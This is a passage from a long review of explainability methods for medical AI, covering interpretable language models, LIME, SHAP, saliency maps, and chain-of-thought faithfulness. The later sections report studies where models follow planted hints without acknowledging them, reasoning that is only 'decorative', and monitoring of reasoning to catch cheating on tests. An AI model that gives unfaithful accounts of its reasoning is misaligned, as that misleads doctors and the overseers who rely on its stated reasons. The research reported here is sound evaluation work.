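The difficulty is greater for text. Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree," and thinks Rudin's choice between readable and opaque models no longer exists in many fields. Some researchers are instead trying to build language models that people can read at least in part.

The largest such attempt among recent models is Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and comes from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, first labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The model processes text much as other language models do, but just before it chooses a word, an extra module rewrites its internal state as a sum. The score of each possible word then splits exactly into three parts:

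score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The unnamed concepts are patterns the model learned without labels, and there are three times as many of them as named concepts. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to the model's prediction at each position. For any passage the model writes, a reader can see which concepts contributed most, which words of the prompt mattered and which training passages were most similar. The similar passages did not necessarily cause the answer.

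If Steerling recommended lisinopril, a doctor might see that a concept such as "blood pressure drugs" raised the word's score. This would hardly help her, because the same concept would raise the scores of other blood pressure drugs. It also wouldn't show how the model arrived at the concept. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

Concepts account for 89 percent of the word scores in the version that follows instructions, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. Named and unnamed concepts also became less cleanly separated during instruction training, when the researchers' measure of overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9. A concept's name therefore describes its role less completely in the version that a doctor would use.

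Steerling's basic model averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Ordinary models of similar size from 2023 and 2024 averaged 48.2 percent (Meta's LLaMA2 7B), 60.0 percent (LLaMA3 8B) and 67.3 percent (OLMo 2 7B). The gap was wider after instruction training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that includes medical questions, Steerling scored 44.6 percent and LLaMA3 scored 68.4 percent.

The ordinary models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so these scores do not isolate the effect of readability on performance. A fairer test compared smaller models with and without the concept module, trained on the same data. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. That result is encouraging, but nobody has yet shown it for a model as capable as those doctors consult today.

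Researchers at OpenAI took a different approach, which makes a model's internal calculations easier to follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

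One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. It has only nine connections:

1. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, the model uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model writes.

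The researchers tested the circuits by freezing everything outside them at average values, and the models could still do the tasks. When they disabled only the circuits, performance collapsed. Reading a circuit also let them predict an error without having to guess which inputs to vary. One model decided how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list would dilute the signal. As predicted, the model failed on long lists.

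*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one, far more than in ordinary models. But the method is still far from producing a medical adviser. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's work, and Gao and colleagues have not kept models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider sparse models very inefficient and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

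Leonelli suggests leaving the language model opaque but not letting it make the decision. The language model would turn a doctor's notes into values for named variables, such as potassium level and kidney function. A Bayesian network, a diagram in which experts specify how each variable affects the probability of others, would then calculate the recommendation, and a language model would put the result into words. A doctor could dispute a particular link in the diagram. Translating notes into variables remains unsolved. If the language model misreads the potassium level, the error may show up as a conflict with other facts, but otherwise the network will base its recommendation on the wrong number. The proposal is conceptual and has no test results yet, though hospitals could try the same division of labour with an existing scoring system.

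### When a readable model is too long to read

Caruana's model for predicting hospital readmission has 4,456 terms. A doctor could understand the graph of any one term, but nobody will study them all, so a pattern like the one for asthma could go unnoticed.

Caruana and colleagues reply that a doctor needs only the terms that matter for her patient, often fewer than 100, and that software can sort them by importance. For one patient with a 93 percent predicted risk, the top entries were drugs used in aggressive cancer treatment. Such a list helps a doctor understand one prediction, but it is less useful to an auditor, who has to search the whole model to find dangerous patterns before they affect anyone.

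Even a short model may have curves that people cannot interpret. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the heat maps in popular additive models are often too irregular to compare with medical knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts every pair of inputs to one smooth hill or valley. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with pairs. Using fewer of these shapes makes the model quicker to inspect but less accurate, so a hospital that wants its staff to read the whole model may have to accept somewhat worse predictions.

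## The case for explaining opaque models after the fact

A hospital can avoid this trade-off by keeping its most accurate model and computing a post-hoc explanation of each output. Rudin objects that such an explanation only imitates the model and must therefore be wrong in some cases. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning.

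Defenders of after-the-fact explanations argue mainly that they can give people functional understanding, which includes being able to predict how a system's output will change when its input changes. A nurse who has seen many explanations of sepsis scores may learn that the score rises steeply when high lactate and low blood pressure occur together. She can then anticipate alarms and notice a score that looks out of place, even if she knows nothing about decision trees. Scientists similarly learn from models that are literally false, such as a frictionless surface in physics.

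Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics hold AI to a higher standard than people. A radiologist's account of why she suspects a tumour doesn't describe the processes in her brain, yet her colleagues rely on it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because her colleagues can ask her follow-up questions, which they can't do with a heatmap. The law may also require more of AI than of people. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice required an account of the procedure the firm had actually applied.

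A post-hoc explanation can help a doctor justify her own decision, though it can't show that the model's output is right. She might record that low blood pressure had raised the model's score most, that she had measured the pressure again, and that the model had performed well on similar patients. Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining explanations with information about how the developer designed and tested the system. They also cite experiments in which explanations helped doctors decide when to overrule an AI system.

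The argument from functional understanding works only if people can make correct predictions from an explanation, and that depends on how the software computes the explanation.

### LIME fits a line near one patient

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case. The software makes slightly altered copies of a patient's data, runs the opaque model on each copy and finds the linear formula that best matches the outputs. In the version tested by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, the software makes 100 copies and chooses the coefficients w that minimise

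Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

Here f(zᵢ) is the model's output for copy i, and zᵢⱼ is the value of input j in that copy. The λ term keeps the coefficients from growing too large. The coefficient for lactate estimates how fast the score rises with lactate for patients similar to this one. LIME only needs to run the model, so it works for both neural networks and collections of trees.

For the same model and patient, the result depends on what counts as close. Suppose a tree-based score jumps by 10 points when lactate passes 2 mmol/L, and the patient's reading is 1.9. If the copies are spread evenly between 1.7 and 2.1, the best-fitting line rises by about 28 points per mmol/L. Widening the range to between 0.9 and 2.9 reduces the slope to about 7, and narrowing it to between 1.85 and 1.95 makes the line flat.

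### SHAP divides the score among the inputs

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's score and a baseline. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the share of input j among d inputs as

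Φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have this patient's values and the rest come from reference data. The formula amounts to adding the patient's values one at a time, noting how much each changes the output, and averaging each input's changes over all orders.

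Suppose a sepsis model has two inputs, lactate and blood pressure. It predicts a risk of 0.10 for a reference patient with normal values for both. The predicted risk rises to 0.20 with high lactate alone, 0.30 with low blood pressure alone, and 0.60 with both.

| Order | Added by high lactate | Added by low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
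| Blood pressure first | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average, the SHAP value | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The baseline and the two SHAP values add up to the patient's score: 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60. A clinician can correctly conclude that both findings raised the score above the baseline and that, by the SHAP method, blood pressure contributed more.

If the patient's lactate were normal, only low blood pressure would remain, and the model would predict a risk of 0.30. That is a fall of 0.30, so she would be wrong to conclude that the risk would be only 0.20 lower. The two findings together add 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP splits this extra amount equally between them, but removing either finding removes all of it.

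The difference could affect care. Suppose the alarm sounds at 0.35 and the nurse suspects that the lactate sample was contaminated. Subtracting lactate's SHAP value from the score gives 0.40, which would still justify the alarm, but rerunning the model with a normal lactate reading gives 0.30, which is too low. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues explain that SHAP values match such changes if and only if the model is additive, meaning that no input's effect depends on another input. Collections of decision trees, such as Epic's second sepsis model, generally aren't additive.

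The SHAP values also depend on the reference patient. In an intensive care unit, the hospital might choose a reference patient who already has low blood pressure and a risk of 0.30. SHAP would then attribute the whole remaining 0.30 to high lactate and nothing to blood pressure, although neither the model nor the patient had changed. No choice of reference would show whether lowering the patient's lactate would help him, because SHAP values describe how the model responds to the lactate reading, not how the disease progresses.

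### Saliency maps mark regions of an image

For an image, an attribution method scores pixels or regions and displays the scores as a heatmap, or saliency map. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Integrated gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a baseline image, often entirely black, to the real one. Like SHAP values, its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real image and the baseline.

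Grad-CAM, a common choice in radiology, works on larger regions. A layer near the end of a convolutional network produces a stack of coarse maps, each showing where a learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly the diagnosis responds to it, adds the maps together and stretches the result over the X-ray.

A heatmap shows where in an image the model responded, but not what it responded to. A bright patch over the heart could mean that the model responded to the heart's size or to a pacemaker wire.

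### Counterfactuals look for a change that flips the result

To compute a counterfactual explanation in its strictest form, the software looks for the smallest change v in the input that gives a different result:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x + v) ≠ c(x)

Here x is the original input and c is the model's decision. For a grid tool, the answer might be that it would have recommended no switching if line 11 had been loaded to 88 percent instead of 96. An engineer can check this claim by running the tool once with the altered load.

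Defining "smallest" requires judging how to compare, say, a change in blood pressure with a change in lactate. Sovrano and colleagues point out that these methods also depend on assumptions about which inputs can change independently. Power redistributes across a grid, so the load on line 11 could not fall while every other load stayed the same. The search usually starts from a random point, so different runs may give different answers.

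### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Users often take a positive attribution score for an input to mean that raising the input would raise the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this inference can fail completely for any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. Linear here means that in a model without interactions between inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's own part of the model.

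Suppose, for example, that a model predicts a patient's risk from heart rate alone. The SHAP value is then his predicted risk minus the average prediction. If the two are equal, the SHAP value is zero, whether the risk curve at his heart rate is rising, falling or flat. More generally, someone could produce any SHAP value by altering a flexible model's predictions for other inputs while leaving them unchanged for inputs close to the patient's.

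The theorem treats the user as someone choosing between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the patient, such as "rising" and "falling". Whatever rule she uses to read the attribution, in the worst case

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which she correctly recognises each of the two behaviours. Tossing a coin also gives two rates that add up to 1.

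This result assumes a model class flexible enough to contain awkward cases, as ordinary neural networks are. It doesn't prove that SHAP misleads users about the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested that too. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They then used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

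These findings weaken the argument from functional understanding, especially for SHAP, because such understanding requires predicting how an output will change. They weaken it less for LIME on tabular data. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest skipping attribution and running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, but a nurse who only wants to know what the score would be with a normal lactate reading needs one extra run.

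### When an explanation narrows down the model

Günther and colleagues (2025) ask the more basic question of whether an explanation reveals anything about the model that the prediction did not. They imagine a user who sees a patient's score and knows only the general type of model, such as a decision tree. Many trees would give the patient that score, but fewer would also produce the explanation. They call the explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other patients that was possible before, and uninformative otherwise.

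Their results also cover two other kinds of explanation, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule such as "lactate above 4 and systolic pressure below 90", together with the share of matching patients who receive the same result. A weak counterfactual is any input that gives a different result, and a strong counterfactual is the one closest to the original input.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
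|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth models in general | Smooth models whose slope is limited and cannot change too quickly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of unlimited depth | Trees with a known depth limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of unlimited depth | Trees with a known depth limit |
| Anchor without exceptions | None of the tree classes studied | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Continuous models and trees of unlimited depth | Trees with a known depth limit |
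| Strong counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Continuous models and trees of any depth |

A tree of unlimited depth can treat tiny groups of patients separately, so it can be consistent with any finite number of explanations and still make any predictions at all for a given set of other patients. Software rarely guarantees that it has found the nearest counterfactual, so the counterfactuals people receive are usually weak.

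Every tree in use has a finite depth, so the negative results concern users who don't know the limit. A vendor can help by disclosing a bound on the model's complexity, or the range of patients for whom an explanation stays roughly the same. The standard of proof is also strict, because it counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what someone could learn from many explanations by reasoning about probabilities, which is closer to how a nurse learns from experience. On the other hand, the bar for "informative" is low, because an explanation passes if it rules out some model behaviour on inputs very close to the patient's.

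If two inputs always have the same value in the real data, SHAP can be uninformative even for a simple model, because it mixes values from different cases and so tests the model on combinations that never occur. A power grid has many such dependencies. To explain a switching tool's decision, SHAP would run the tool on line loads taken from different moments. Together, these loads might be physically impossible, but the tool's response to them would still influence the explanation.

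### Unstable explanations and conflicting ones

LIME can give different results when run twice on the same patient, because it draws the altered copies at random. SHAP values can vary between patients who seem alike. Günther and colleagues looked at one patient's 50 nearest neighbours in a heart disease dataset and found that age had SHAP values of opposite sign for some people of nearly the same age. Researchers have also changed heatmaps by altering images in ways people can't see, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI.

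Leonelli argues that approximating a complex model with a simple one inevitably produces instability, and that someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing only the approximation. That goes too far for SHAP, whose exact values come from the model's own outputs. Instability isn't always a fault either. If a model treats two similar patients very differently, faithful explanations have to differ too. Instability is damaging when the model behaves the same way for both patients and only the explanation changes.

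Different methods also give conflicting explanations of the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 percent of the practitioners interviewed had run into such conflicts in their daily work. In 86 percent of responses to a separate survey, people either settled conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites measurements across six methods and four benchmarks in which the typical rank correlation between methods was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings of the inputs.

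According to the same work, many of these conflicts are only apparent, because the methods compute different quantities. In the sepsis example, high lactate adds 0.10 to the reference patient's risk and has a SHAP value of 0.20, while removing it from this patient lowers the risk by 0.30. All three numbers are correct. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining several explanations to reduce the danger of a misleading one. This makes sense for repeated runs of LIME, where averaging reduces random variation, but an average of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 would not answer any question a clinician is likely to ask.

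### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

Researchers can compare a heatmap with a radiologist's outline of where disease appears on an X-ray. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) made this comparison for seven heatmap methods and ten conditions. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven located disease less well than radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex shapes.

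Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 findings at Stanford, they checked whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM saliency map lay inside the region that radiologists had outlined. It did for 57.5 percent of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1 percent with a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches. When radiologists marked a single point, it lay inside the region for 88.8 percent of findings.

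The researchers also tested whether heatmaps could reveal a classifier's false alarms. A doctor might reasonably suspect a mistake if a map is spread over the background instead of the chest. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tried to use this to separate correct positive findings from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measure scored 0.48 and 0.52 for the two classifiers at the original hospital, while the classifiers' own confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66. Combining the heatmap measure with confidence raised the score by no more than about 0.01 at any site.

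In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of the convolutional network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1 percent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50.3 percent. At the original hospital, selecting by heatmap slightly raised the error rate. A hospital therefore could not tune a heatmap-based warning on one site's data and rely on it elsewhere. The measure is crude because it checks only whether the heatmap falls on the chest, not on the disease. A radiologist looking at the same heatmaps might catch errors that the measure missed.

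A heatmap that misses the disease may still be faithful, because the classifier may have relied on the wrong part of the image. Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the output changes. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compared the resulting maps with Grad-CAM-type heatmaps for two classifiers. The rank correlations were 0.20 and 0.14, so the heatmaps were only weakly related to what the classifiers used. However, covering a patch creates an unnatural image, and the result can depend on the patch's size and what replaces it.

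The results in *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* (Singh, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025), a review of 67 medical imaging studies, do not support its claim that LIME and SHAP achieve "only 30–40% fidelity" to the model. It reports 0.81 for LIME, 0.38 for SHAP and 0.54 for Grad-CAM, so the range fits only SHAP. These numbers are correlations between an explanation's importance scores and the model's response when software masks parts of the image, so 0.38 does not mean that 38 percent of explanations are right. For the same reason, they cannot support the review's statement that explanations misrepresent models in 55 to 68 percent of cases.

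### Attribution for models that read and write text

Heatmaps work even less well for models that take an image and answer in words. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) applied the patch-covering test to several of these models on chest X-rays, using heatmaps made from the models' attention weights. For versions of Google's MedGemma and for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, the highlighted regions tended to be slightly less important to the answer than the rest, with correlations between −0.17 and −0.05. On another dataset, the correlations for MedGemma were about 0.06, still close to zero. Five other ways of computing heatmaps for MedGemma did little or no better.

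A third model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14. But it gave the same answer without the image in 99.1 percent of cases, so it made almost no use of the image that a heatmap could explain. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the study's tests of whether heatmaps fall on the disease more than expected by chance, which suggests that the tests can detect a useful map.

To apply SHAP to a language model's text, an engineer must decide what counts as an input. The prompt in the blood pressure case might contain 3,000 tokens. The Shapley formula uses every subset of the inputs, which means four subsets for the two-input sepsis model, about a million for 20 inputs and roughly 10⁹⁰³ for 3,000 tokens. Software can sample the subsets, but deleting scattered words leaves broken text that no doctor would send. Treating whole passages as inputs is more practical. If the prompt has six parts,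 including the question, the laboratory results and the guideline, 64 runs cover every combination.

The engineer must also turn the model's answer into a number. One choice is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer it wrote:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

This calculation needs no random draws, so random variation in the wording doesn't affect it. However, different parts of an answer can have different causes, so the engineer may prefer to explain only the drug name, or to compare the probabilities of lisinopril and another drug. These choices can give different attributions for the same recommendation.

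The model's own earlier text can also hide the importance of an input. Suppose the model wrote "potassium is normal" before recommending lisinopril. If the engineer deletes the laboratory results but keeps that sentence, the probability of "lisinopril" may hardly change, because the conclusion drawn from the results is still in the text. The results would then seem unimportant, even though the recommendation depended on them.

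Shapley values have an advantage over deleting one passage at a time. If the potassium reading appears in both the laboratory results and a doctor's note, and either is enough to produce the recommendation, deleting one changes nothing, so each passage appears to have no influence. The Shapley formula also includes prompts with neither passage, and it gives each passage half the credit.

*Clinical AI in Radiology*, a 2026 review, describes TokenSHAP, which applies the Shapley approach to individual tokens, as more reliable than attention weights. *TokenShapley* (2025) introduces a different method, which needs much less computation because it avoids running the model on thousands of altered prompts. The method compares the model's internal state as it writes each word with its internal states for the words in the prompt, then divides the credit among the prompt words with the most similar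 states. But a prompt word can have a similar state without influencing the answer, and the method does not test whether removing a passage would have changed the answer.

A language model may also answer from what it learned in training and ignore the documents in its prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends TokenShapley to separate the two cases. If a prompt has k passages, the extended method counts a passage as an active source when it receives at least 1/k of the total score. The largest share is never below the average, so at least one passage always counts as a source unless every score is zero. A hospital guideline could therefore appear as the source of a recommendation that the model would have made without it.

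The computing time for an explanation depends mostly on how many times the model must run. For tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues set SHAP to combine 500 subsets of inputs with 100 reference cases, which requires up to 50,000 runs per explanation. A small risk model can do this quickly, but a language model that needed one second per run would take about 14 hours, although several processors could share the work. The patch-covering test takes 256 runs per image, and the 64 combinations of six passages would take the same language model about a minute.

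Limited access to a model can be a bigger obstacle than cost. TokenShapley needs the model's internal states. Companies that rent out models over the internet generally don't provide these, and some don't provide token probabilities either. A hospital that rents such a model can still run the case again with a passage deleted or changed and see whether the output changes.

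## The case for letting language models explain themselves

A doctor who wants to know why a language model recommended lisinopril can also ask it. The model answers in plain English and takes follow-up questions, unlike a heatmap or a chart of SHAP values. This fits the FDA's preference for plain language and EASA's preference for giving users more detail on request. Mesinovic and colleagues add that a model could adapt its wording to a patient's reading level and show which record or scan each statement came from.

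The weakness of this approach is that a language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation, including one it reached for other reasons. How much this matters depends on the kind of text the doctor is reading.

### Reasoning, rationales and citations

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The model chooses each word based on all the text so far, so the chain can influence the answer, much as written working helps a person multiply two long numbers. But the model might have given the same answer whatever it wrote. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

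When a doctor asks a model to explain a recommendation it has already made, the model generates new text that cannot have influenced the recommendation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that such explanations reflect genuine introspection, and warns that a model may tell users what they want to hear. Asking for an explanation along with the answer can also make the answer less accurate.

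A citation points to a document, such as the hospital's guideline on hypertension. The doctor can open the guideline to check whether the recommendation is justified, but the citation doesn't show how the model arrived at the recommendation.

### Planting a hint in the question

Nobody has a complete list of the real causes of a model's answer to compare with its stated reasons. Researchers therefore usually add one cause themselves and see whether the model reports it:

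1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
2. They ask it again with a hint that favours another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of them, the rate is 25 percent.

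Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they arranged a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

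In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so a reader could not take length as a sign of faithfulness.

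### What newer models acknowledge

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights and collected 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better. The rate also depended on the hint, at 79.4 percent for an answer key obtained through unauthorised access, 53.9 percent for the professor's opinion, and 35.5 percent for a reminder of the model's own supposed earlier answer. Of these hints, the professor's opinion is the closest match to a doctor typing "I think this is pneumonia" before asking for a diagnosis.

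DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests the scores differ because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. The judging method alone can make a large difference. The rate for the professor hint was 97.3 percent when software counted most mentions of the professor as an acknowledgement, but 53.9 percent when another language model judged whether the reasoning had depended on the professor's opinion. Young (2026) compares three ways of judging the same answers in a companion paper and argues that faithfulness measured this way is not an objective property of a model.

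The newest hint-based test of chain-of-thought faithfulness, described in *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* (Redwood Research, 2026), covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that its recent models followed hints too rarely for the test to be informative. Redwood Research found that every Claude model still followed them, though less often when the hint was wrong. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most models and rarely mentioned doing so, while the older GPT-5 was fairly faithful.

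All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because a model may solve a question on the second attempt without using the hint and so have nothing to acknowledge. Excluding questions that the models sometimes solved unaided reduced the gap to 19 points.

In 2023, models almost never acknowledged the hints, whereas many now do so most of the time, although the studies used different hints and judges. The GPT-5.6 result shows that this trend can reverse from one version to the next, so a hospital can't assume that a test of last year's model applies to this year's.

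### Is an omission a false explanation?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these tests are too strict. A model performs many calculations in parallel, and any account of them in words must leave things out. An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may therefore be incomplete without being false.

An explanation can reasonably leave out small influences, but the test counts only hints that changed the answer. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include every causally important factor, though not every calculation. An explanation that left out the decisive factor, even if everything it said were true, would probably also fail to meet the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

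OpenAI's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls faithfulness too stringent a requirement and hard or even impossible to measure. It uses a less demanding standard, monitorability, which is whether someone who reads the model's reasoning can predict a particular property of its behaviour, such as whether it cheats on a test. A model multiplying long numbers may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, for example, and a reader can still follow its reasoning.

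This standard suits a developer looking for a known kind of misbehaviour, but it suits a patient less well because she doesn't know in advance which factor to look for. Guan and colleagues also say that OpenAI tries not to apply strong training pressure directly to the chain of thought, since monitoring relies on the chain staying informative. If a company trained a medical model to write reasoning that doctors like, that reasoning could become more plausible and less faithful.

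### Predicting what the model will do next

The best evidence in favour of self-explanation comes from a test without planted hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases. In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient, says whether he has heart disease and explains why. An observer then predicts the model's answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

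gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, they correct 30 percent of the observer's mistakes, so the gain is 30 percent (0.09 / 0.30).

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Chains of thought helped the observers, as did explanations written for users. A model's own explanations were more useful than a different model's explanations of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

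These results support the argument from functional understanding better than the tests of SHAP did, although the tasks were different. However, the observers were five other language models, and each patient was described by a short list of categories, so it is unclear how much a doctor would gain from explanations of real cases. Some explanations also led all five observers to the wrong prediction, from 6 percent of cases for the best model to 15 percent for the worst. In one such case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men, citing the principle of not intervening, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians.

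### Do the stated reasons drive the diagnosis?

Medical researchers often take a chain of thought at face value. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers that use chains of thought. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 relied on the chain to show how the model reasoned. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning.

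*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' reasoning reflected edits to medical exam questions. One question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute illness and gave the same answer. They made similar edits to patients' ages and symptoms. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9 percent of the edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

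Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged it still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. The reasoning was worrying, though, because it rarely mentioned the new fact, even to dismiss it.

The researchers also deleted, altered and reordered steps in the models' reasoning. For 12 of 14 models, this changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't determine the answer. They point out that this is a weaker criticism than unfaithfulness, because decorative reasoning may still correctly describe the model's reasons for its answer. Most of the models were also far smaller than those doctors consult today.

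Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a more direct test of the reasons models give when asked. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answers. When they removed those concepts from the questions one at a time and asked again, only 23.3 percent of the removals changed the answer.

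This figure probably understates how many of the concepts mattered, because removing one of two overlapping findings, such as a fever and a cough, can leave the answer unchanged even if the model used both. Bolla and colleagues also found that removing a concept changed wrong answers more often than right ones (39.8 percent of the time against 21.2 percent). They suspect that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler possible explanation is that models are less confident in their wrong answers, so almost any edit can change them.

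Two of the models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Google's MedGemma, gave the same answer 94 percent of the time but shared only about 9 percent of the concepts they cited. If a hospital uses one as a second opinion on the other, a matching diagnosis does not confirm either model's reasons.

### Checking a citation

A citation is the easiest part of a self-explanation for a doctor to verify. She can check whether the document exists and supports the sentence that cites it without knowing anything about the model. Many systems search a library and give the model the documents they find so that it can cite them. Mesinovic and colleagues warn that the search may return poor material and that the model may still invent facts.

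A citation to a real document can also mislead. Suppose the guideline recommends lisinopril only after a recent potassium test, and the model cites it to support the statement that lisinopril is a suitable first drug. A busy doctor who checks only the title will miss the test requirement.

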